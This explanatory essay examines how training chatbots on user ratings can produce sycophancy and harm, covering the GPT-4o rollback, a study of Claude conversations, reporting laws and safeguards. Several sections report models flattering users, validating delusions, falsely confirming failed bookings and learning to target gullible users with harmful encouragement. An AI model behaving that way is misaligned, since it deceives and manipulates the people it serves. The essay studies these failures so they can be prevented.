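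## Why user approval can make a model more harmful

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer when they clicked, often before they could tell whether it was true or did them any good. Ratings are still useful because people mostly like answers that help them. But users sometimes want to hear something that is bad for them, or don't notice a mistake, and training on their approval makes the model more likely to give such answers.

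The best-known result is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who rate them instead of giving better answers.

### How a rating signal can change which answer wins

Developers usually add several reward signals together. In an invented case, a woman with no other job tells a chatbot at one in the morning that her manager humiliated her and that she is about to resign by email. The chatbot could suggest saving the email as a draft and rereading it after breakfast, or it could call her brave and improve the wording.

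The developer's main signal scores answers against its written guidelines. A second signal predicts the chance of a thumbs-up. If the second signal has weight *w*, then

**total = (1 − w) × main score + w × rating score**

| Answer | Main score | Rating score | Total, *w* = 0.2 | Total, *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until morning | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Send it now | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

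With a weight of 0.2, training still favours the cautious answer. With 0.4, it favours the flattering one, although the main signal scores both answers exactly as before. The result reverses when

**w > main gap ÷ (main gap + rating gap) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.6) = 1/3**

Several small changes can cross this threshold together. Suppose two teams each add a signal with a weight of 0.2, and both signals favour flattering answers to the same degree. Each team tests its own change and finds that the cautious answer still scores higher. When the developer combines the changes, the new signals have a total weight of 0.4, and the flattering answer scores higher.

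### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar seems to have happened to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each update, it tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them. The April update changed how the model used feedback and memory and gave it fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

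Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI didn't report results from a version trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem they caused.

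The updated model did more than flatter people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It passed through four kinds of checks before release:

- **Offline tests** generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, whose work wasn't yet part of the release process.
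- **Safety tests** that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A woman about to resign isn't malicious, and her question isn't obviously high-stakes.
- **Expert testers** tried the model by hand. Some thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.
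- **A/B tests**, in which a small number of users received the new version, suggested that people liked it.

The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault because they measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, and so rewarded much the same thing as the new training signal. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well on them.

OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision had some justification, since a company that always put vague misgivings ahead of its measurements would release very little. But delaying a personality update by a week to investigate would have done little harm, and a flawed update could affect ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

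| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completes the release |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, it concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | It begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Chief executive Sam Altman announces that free users have the old version back, with paid users to follow |
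| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

Fortune, which reported Altman's announcement, pointed out that the new personality violated OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The Model Spec already included a rule against flattering users or always agreeing with them, but OpenAI had no release test to enforce it.

User feedback also helped to expose the fault. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot praised almost any idea, and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI monitored user feedback among other signals over the weekend, but didn't reveal how much came through its report form and how much from social media.

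These complaints and the favourable A/B results can both be accurate. A user who is told that their business plan is brilliant has little reason to object until they compare answers with other people and find that everyone received the same praise.

### OpenAI's promises and what followed

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Between them, the two accounts promised to:

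- give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when using feedback;
- test for sycophancy before releasing a model;
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- improve its offline tests and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
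- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provided the clearest evidence that the company had kept a promise. It reports that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In the resignation example, this would be like deducting points from the flattering answer. That answer leads by 0.06 when the rating weight is 0.4, so a deduction of more than 0.06 would put the cautious answer back in front.

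On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users. OpenAI didn't say whether the grader that supplied the training reward also scored these tests. If it did, the figures may be too favourable, because the model could have learned kinds of sycophancy that the grader misses.

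Later evidence is less complete. The safety report that OpenAI published with its August 2026 update to ChatGPT covers emotional reliance and mental health but has no separate section on sycophancy. The company may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results.

The August report discloses limitations, as promised. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policies fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with the new one. OpenAI released the new model anyway, noting that live tests had shown no increase in undesirable answers. In April 2025, too, a live test was reassuring while another source gave a worrying result. But the later live test counted bad answers and didn't just measure how much users liked the model's answers, so it was a much better reason to go ahead. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and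 investigate why the simulated and live results differed.

A model's behaviour can now stop its launch. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems cited high levels of deception when the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and that the model was also willing to go beyond what users had asked. Deception was on the 2025 list of blocking concerns. The case doesn't show that OpenAI would withhold a model for flattery, which is less alarming and which users enjoy.

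The promise about long-term satisfaction is the hardest to check. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company "changed how we use feedback" and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it doesn't describe either change. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful, although someone who has become dependent on a chatbot also returns every day.

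### Ratings of conversations that could weaken users' judgement

Users can also approve of responses that don't benefit them for reasons other than flattery. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead a user to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that isn't really theirs, or act against their own values. The researchers could see only the transcripts, so they mostly measured the risk of these outcomes rather than the outcomes themselves.

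After a smaller model had screened out irrelevant conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. According to Anthropic, severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, compared with one in 2,100 for moral judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations. Sycophantic validation was the most common route to false beliefs. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed users' claims that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

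The researchers then analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Training directly on these ratings could therefore reinforce the behaviour that creates these risks.

The pattern changed when users showed signs of having been harmed. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then returned upset, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Users rated these conversations well below average, along with those in which they had adopted Claude's moral judgements in place of their own. But users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave more thumbs-ups than average, presumably because they thought the chatbot had helped them see the truth.

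The researchers often identified harmful actions by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected. Those ratings do not show that ratings generally fall once people feel the consequences of harm. If a user regrets a message but never reopens the chat, the data contains no record of that regret, and any thumbs-up they gave earlier remains.

The study has other limitations. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and the study covered only Claude. The automated grades were within one level of human grades more than 95% of the time, but this is a weak test. On a four-level scale, a grader that always chose "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The study gives good reason to distrust ratings in personal conversations,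 but it doesn't show that users prefer to be misled.

Developers rarely train on raw ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, a type of reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The experiment had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user invited a disempowering answer, for example by asking Claude to make a personal decision for them. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce one.
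2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each.
3. Opus labelled each answer as supporting disempowerment or not.
4. The preference model chose its highest-scoring answer from groups of increasing size. Choosing the best of 32 puts more pressure on the answers than choosing the best of two, so any bias in the preference model should become more visible.

The share of disempowering answers changed little as the groups grew. The preference model was therefore less biased towards such answers than raw ratings would suggest, but it did little to prevent them. The conversations were artificial, and Opus sometimes labelled apparently equivalent answers differently. Still, a developer can't assume that an ordinary preference model will cancel out the bias in users' ratings.

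### Training a model on simulated users' approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on approval could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all their tests. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which also rated its answers. They trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the updated model.

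| Setting | Behaviour the model learned |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs again | It encourages the plan |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | It claims that the booking succeeded, or tries to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | It leaves out the risks |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | It strongly agrees with the user's apparent opinion, even an extreme one |

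Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking case, any user who can't see the error message may be grateful for a false confirmation, even if they aren't vulnerable.

In the first setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful plans while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It could still target these users when their descriptions didn't suggest they were gullible, as long as something in the context distinguished them from other users.

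Average approval would hardly reveal this. Suppose that 70% of ordinary users approve of a model's answers before and after training, while approval among the susceptible 2% rises from 50% to 95%. Overall approval would rise only from 69.6% to 70.5%, which would appear in an A/B test as a slight improvement.

A model can target users in this way because the person who rates an answer also wrote the conversation. A paid annotator usually judges someone else's chat, which gives the model no clues about the annotator's weaknesses, so the model can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. After the GPT-4o update, the AI newsletter Interconnects made the related suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer.

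The experiment's main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and they concede that one setting was unrealistic because users who took up a harmful habit had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly. The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit feedback that rewards harmful answers if it exists, but not how many people give such feedback. Real ratings are also much scarcer than simulated ones, which should make it harder for a model to learn about a small group of users. But the ratings of Claude conversations suggest that some real users do reward answers that could harm them.

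Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. Meta's 2025 experiment with heart reactions provides milder evidence from a live product. Together these results are fairly convincing evidence that training on user approval can make a model more harmful. The evidence that such training would lead a model to single out a vulnerable minority of real users is weaker.

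### Safeguards

The safest option is to use ratings only to find problems. A cluster of thumbs-downs can lead reviewers to a faulty answer without directly changing the model, and a false alarm wastes only some of their time. But the developer gives up an easy source of information about what users find helpful. It also has to be careful when choosing between versions, because always releasing the candidate with the most thumbs-ups still selects for approval, though choosing five times a year exerts far less pressure than thousands of training steps.

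A developer that trains on ratings can limit their weight. In the resignation example, any weight below one third keeps the cautious answer ahead. But the safe weight depends on how well the main signal detects the harm. If the main signal scored the cautious answer only 0.02 higher, and the rating gap remained 0.6, the flattering answer would win at any weight above about 3% (0.02 ÷ 0.62). A cap is therefore worth having as a second line of defence, but it offers the least protection against harms that the developer's other measures miss.

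Delayed ratings are more promising in some cases. The woman who resigned, for example, could report a week later that she regretted it. *Who's in Charge?* recommends research into training on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction. But its results also suggest that delayed ratings have a limit, because people who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. Signs of users adopting false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations, and signs of users acting against their own values appeared in 0.018%, so delayed ratings could miss the larger group. Asking about events would work better than asking about satisfaction. A pleased but misinformed user is less likely to give a misleading answer to "Did you stop taking any medicine?" than to "Was this helpful?"

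Training a model to maximize long-term approval can also go wrong, because a chatbot could increase that approval by making people dependent. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve. Their own attempts at such training, with up to ten steps, were too unstable to test this properly. Until someone tests it, delayed user feedback seems better suited to checking a model than to rewarding it.

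Expert review can catch problems that nobody has learned to measure, as it nearly did with GPT-4o. For that to work, testers need to know to look for sycophancy, and someone has to investigate their doubts before release. Testers should also pose as lonely, angry or overconfident users, because a model that directs harmful behavior at only a few people will seem normal to a confident engineer.

Experts can't read every conversation used in training, so a developer may want another model to remove the harmful ones. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of such a filter using GPT-4o-mini. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which is harder to detect. In other settings, the filter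 removed the obviously harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

Ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which made the training look more effective than it was. The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When the researchers let the model reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

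Dedicated tests are necessary, but they must resemble the conversations in which the harm occurs. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to flag the manipulative models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models scored no differently than before training. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, though usually only the developer can do this.

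A developer could also test for targeting directly by writing pairs of conversations that differ only in what the user reveals about themselves. In one version of the resignation chat, the woman writes that she always does what the chatbot suggests, and in the other she mentions that she will talk to her sister first. Suppose the developer runs 500 pairs on various subjects, and the model encourages the harmful choice in 25 conversations with dependent users and five with independent ones. That difference is very unlikely to be chance, but a developer who looked only at the overall failure rate of 3% would miss it.

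## Judging a feedback programme from outside

Most of the tests described so far need the developer's data. A regulator, a journalist or the parent of a child who got a frightening answer can't replay a million conversations or read the queue of reports. How much they can learn depends heavily on what the law requires developers to do and disclose. As of December 2026, most binding rules concern severe incidents, and few would require a developer to act on an ordinary harmful output such as a wrong medicine dose.

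### Laws and standards

| Rule | Force | Who must do what | Ordinary harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Binding, but largely without effect until December 2027 | Companies that sell high-risk AI systems must monitor them and report serious incidents | Monitoring may pick them up, but the company needn't report them |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must track and report serious incidents | Not covered |
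| EU Code of Practice, Measure 3.5 | Voluntary | Developers that sign must monitor their models after release and consider collecting user feedback | Covered only if they bear on large-scale risks |
| EU AI Act, Article 5, as amended | Binding since 2 December 2026 | Providers need reasonable safeguards against sexual images of real people made without consent and against child abuse material | Only these two kinds |
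| China's interim measures on generative AI | Binding since August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public must handle complaints and correct models that produce illegal content | Users can complain about them, but the duty to correct the model covers illegal content |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models must report critical safety incidents to the state | Not covered |
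| California's SB 243 | Binding since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots must have a published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | Suicide and self-harm only |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Any organisation that uses it should let users report problems and take the reports into account when evaluating its system | Covered |

The EU's AI Act is strictest about systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. General chatbots normally aren't in this class. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, the duty to monitor high-risk systems exists so that companies can learn from use and correct faults in time. Under the current wording of the European Commission's *Article 72*, a company must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how its system performs, whether from business customers or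 "other sources". The article doesn't mention complaints from users, so a company could apparently comply without a report button.

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a company to report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure. The company must then investigate and take corrective action, but before it has told the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.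 A developer who usually edits the system prompt within hours would be wise to save the faulty version first.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system, although it provides little warning for now. Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk start later. According to the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Most systems already on sale by those dates will be exempt from the rules unless their design changes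 significantly.

A separate part of the Act, which matters more to chatbot developers, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing it a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

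Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the Code's deadlines, which are similar to those for high-risk systems and include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer also has to send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The full report must include any related patterns the developer found in its monitoring, such as data on near misses. If 30 people reported dangerous advice about a medicine and somebody then died after following it, the developer would probably have to tell the AI Office about those reports, but only because of the death.

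The Code's monitoring measure, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists end-user feedback first among 11 example methods, which also include anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties. Developers that sign the Code must consider the examples but don't have to adopt any particular one. The measure is meant to detect systemic risks, chiefly weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and large-scale manipulation. A model that flatters users might count as manipulative, but one that recommends honey for babies almost certainly falls outside the measure.

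One new EU rule does connect reports to corrections. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can apply to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council explain in the regulation's introduction that safeguards should also "correct observed or reported misuse". A provider that ignored repeated reports of such material would therefore be in a weak legal position, but there is no equivalent rule for dangerous medical advice.

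China's rules are the broadest of the binding ones. Companies must make it easy to complain, publish their complaints procedure and response times, deal with complaints promptly and tell people the result. When they discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model (by further training, for example) and notify the authorities. A Chinese user has a right to the reply that CCDH's researchers mostly didn't get from OpenAI. But illegal content in China includes political speech that the state forbids, so correcting the model can make it less truthful. It is unclear whether an error about a medicine would trigger the duty to correct the model.

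In the United States, the most relevant duties come from state law. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also requires the state's emergency office to accept reports from the public. But the threshold for a critical safety incident is very high. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

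California's SB 243 is closer to everyday use: it requires companion chatbot operators to report to the state each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, and it lets people injured by a violation sue. The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety because it rises both when the chatbot recognises more people in danger and when more people in danger use it. It also leaves out people in danger whom the chatbot failed to recognise.

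The voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is the best match for ordinary failures. It recommends that organisations give users and affected communities a way to report problems and challenge a system's decisions, and that they use this feedback in their evaluations. But Frik and colleagues point out that no official standard explains how to build a feedback tool that people can find and understand. A company that collects reports through an email address nobody checks could claim to follow the framework, just like one with a clear form and a weekly review.

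### What developers publish about reports

The law rarely requires developers to publish anything about user reports, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. The main publications discussed so far contain the following.

| Developer | What it has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rates of some harmful outputs in real traffic, results on errors that users flagged, and a detailed account of the flattering GPT-4o update | How many reports of harm arrived, how many OpenAI confirmed and what it did about them |
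| Anthropic | A study of over 500,000 rated conversations, and test results on conversations that users shared through the feedback button | The number of reports of harm and their outcomes |
| Google | An account of the AI Overviews failures, with a rate of policy violations and the changes it made | Comparable figures for Gemini, and how far user reports led to the changes |
| Meta | For BlenderBot 3, the shared conversations, users' flags and crowdworkers' verdicts, and for Meta AI, the effects of training on hearts | Anything like the BlenderBot data for Meta AI |

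Meta's 2023 release remains the most useful to outsiders because they can calculate from it what share of inappropriate messages users reported. The release covered conversations with a research chatbot, and publishing Meta AI conversations in the same way would expose far more private information. Publishing only totals would expose very little. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish totals for some other things, including the child abuse material they report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

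The EU's Digital Services Act is one guide to what a useful report might contain. All but small companies that host other people's content must publish, at least once a year, how many notices of illegal content they received, sorted by type, what they did about them and the median time they took to act. How far this applies to a chatbot's private answers is unsettled, since the law was written with users' posts in mind. A chatbot developer could still publish the same figures for harmful outputs voluntarily.

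Developers reasonably worry that publishing report counts would make a company with a prominent report button look worse than one that hid the button in a menu. The first company would have more reports, and newspapers would probably call its chatbot more dangerous. Publishing the result of a random audit beside the number of reports would largely solve the problem. If company A had 5,000 confirmed reports and an estimated 50,000 harmful conversations, and company B had 500 reports and 100,000 harmful conversations, readers could see that A's model did less harm and that users reported 10% of A's harmful conversations but only 0.5% of B's. The comparison would work only if both companies defined harm in the same way, which nothing currently requires.

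### Reporting to someone else

A person who gets no answer from the developer can report harm from an AI system to the AI Incident Database, an independent public collection. *ChatGPT Incidents and Issues* (Lam, 2023) describes an influx of ChatGPT cases in January 2023, including cheating in exams, amateur malware and invented citations. The database lists "incidents" separately from "issues", in which no real-world harm has yet occurred. If a pharmacist stops a customer from taking a dangerous remedy that a chatbot recommended, the case is an issue. Developers should want to hear about issues as much as incidents, because the same recommendation could harm someone who doesn't ask a pharmacist.

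The database is useful for learning what can go wrong, but it is a poor guide to how often. News outlets are more likely to cover students cheating with ChatGPT than a slightly wrong dose, so the database has the same gaps as user reports and probably some larger ones.

Unlike a database, a regulator can compel a company to respond. Anyone in the EU who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the responsible authority. Under the changes of July 2026, this is generally the AI Office when the same company makes both the model and the chatbot. But the complainant has to point to a breach of the Act, and a harmful answer often isn't one.

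Other laws sometimes fit better. In 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his sons, and mixed in true details about his family and home town. Noyb relied on the rule that companies must keep personal data accurate. Holmen had only asked about himself, so this was a failure in ordinary use. However, the argument works only for answers about real people.

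In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system designed for AI flaws, in a paper called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) compares it to "white-hat" hacking, in which outsiders look for security holes in order to get them fixed. The proposal has three parts:

- **A standard report.** The reporter states which system and version failed, what happened, how to reproduce it and which of the developer's policies it seems to break.
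- **Legal protection.** Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover far more than security holes, and would promise not to sue people who investigate in good faith and follow the rules.
- **A coordination centre.** It would pass each report to every company that might have the same flaw.

Pooling reports across companies matters because models learn from much the same text and often share mistakes. If one chatbot recommends honey for babies, others may too. Today each company might get one report and treat it as an oddity. A shared reporting centre that received three would see a pattern and could warn companies that had received none.

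Legal protection does more for researchers than for ordinary users, who are unlikely to break a company's terms by asking about a cough. A researcher who invents 200 job seekers to test for bias has more need of it, since the company could treat the test as abuse and close the account. The EU Code of Practice gives limited protection. A developer that signs it promises not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. But the promise appears in a passage about evaluators who have been given access to test for systemic risk, so a researcher who uses an ordinary account can't safely rely on it.

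The strongest reason for independent reporting is that a developer can lose a report, misjudge it or have an interest in keeping it quiet. An outside body might have passed the early forum post about Sydney to someone who could act on it. Outside bodies can also hear from people who have never used the chatbot, such as the victim of a scam or the wife of a man whose delusions it encouraged.

Developers have serious concerns about privacy, because a useful report often includes a conversation about someone's health or marriage, and every organisation that stores a copy could leak it. An outside body also can't check a screenshot against the company's records, and many of the screenshots that circulated after the launch of AI Overviews were fake. The sensible arrangement is for the outside body to keep a short description and the report number, and for the company to keep the conversation and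 confirm whether it is genuine. Outsiders would still have to take the company's word in disputed cases, unless an auditor can inspect the records.

Security is a good reason to delay publishing a jailbreak, since anyone who reads about it can use it. It is a much weaker reason for secrecy about failures in ordinary use. Telling the public that a chatbot recommends honey for babies doesn't help attackers, and it might protect a baby before the developer fixes the chatbot.

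The volume of reports could be the hardest problem, and AI has made it worse. Lam recorded an early example in which Immunefi, a site that pays people for finding security flaws, banned reports written by ChatGPT because its reviewers received too many poor ones to handle. A standard form would help with honest but vague reports. It wouldn't stop a large number of false reports that are fluent and well structured, so a coordination centre would need enough staff to reproduce failures before passing them on. If developers paid for those staff, the centre would be less independent.

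### Questions for an assessor

The following questions cover most of what an outsider would want to know. The last column applies them to OpenAI, using its public documents.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can a harmed user find the channel? | A trial in which people unfamiliar with the product try to report a bad answer, including some without an account | Partly. OpenAI offers several routes, one of them open to people who aren't signed in, but has published no such trial |
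| What share of reports does the developer confirm? | Counts of reports received, checked and confirmed, by type of harm | Unknown. Its accounts of the GPT-4o failure and the mental-health update give no such counts |
| How long does a fix take? | Dates of the first report, the confirmation and each correction | Known for one prominent case, the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI rolled back within days |
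| Does the failure return? | Results for every new version on a permanent test of old failures | Partly. OpenAI reruns tests built from difficult conversations and user-flagged errors, but it changes its tests and graders over time |
| Does the developer audit random conversations? | The sampling method, the sample size, the reviewers' error rates and the results | Partly. It estimates rates of misbehaviour from large samples of traffic, but leaves out users who opt out of training and doesn't estimate how much harm users report |
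| Do ratings feed training? | A description of the reward signals, their weights and the tests for flattery | They did in the GPT-4o update. OpenAI has since changed how it uses feedback, without explaining how |

OpenAI measures its models fairly well but does badly at accounting for what happens to individual reports. An outsider can look up the company's forecast of how often a new model will break its mental-health rules, but can't find out whether anyone acts when a parent reports a dangerous answer.

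Even good answers to these questions can mislead. A high share of confirmed reports could mean that the form is so hard to find that only very determined people use it. BlenderBot 3's users could flag any message with little effort, and crowdworkers agreed with just over half of the "inappropriate" flags, which is a respectable share for a channel that easy to use. Fix times can also mislead. If a developer confirms 100 failures, corrects 40 within a week and never corrects the other 60, it can report a median time to fix of under a week, because the median covers only corrected failures. A better measure is the share of confirmed failures that the developer corrected within 30 days.

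When a developer won't provide the figures, an assessor can learn something by experiment. CCDH tested whether OpenAI replied to reports. A larger test could show whether reports lead to corrections:

1. Find 40 mild, repeatable failures on unrelated subjects.
2. Choose 20 at random and have ordinary account holders report them.
3. After three months, ask all 40 questions again, many times each.

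The assessor needs the unreported half for comparison, because a new model version corrects many mistakes that nobody reported. Suppose the model has stopped making 14 of the 20 reported mistakes but only six of the 20 unreported ones. If reporting had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear only about 3% of the time. A smaller gap would be harder to interpret, since one report per failure may be too few to get a developer's attention. The assessor should report anything dangerous immediately and leave it out of the experiment, because somebody could be hurt if the warning were withheld for three months.
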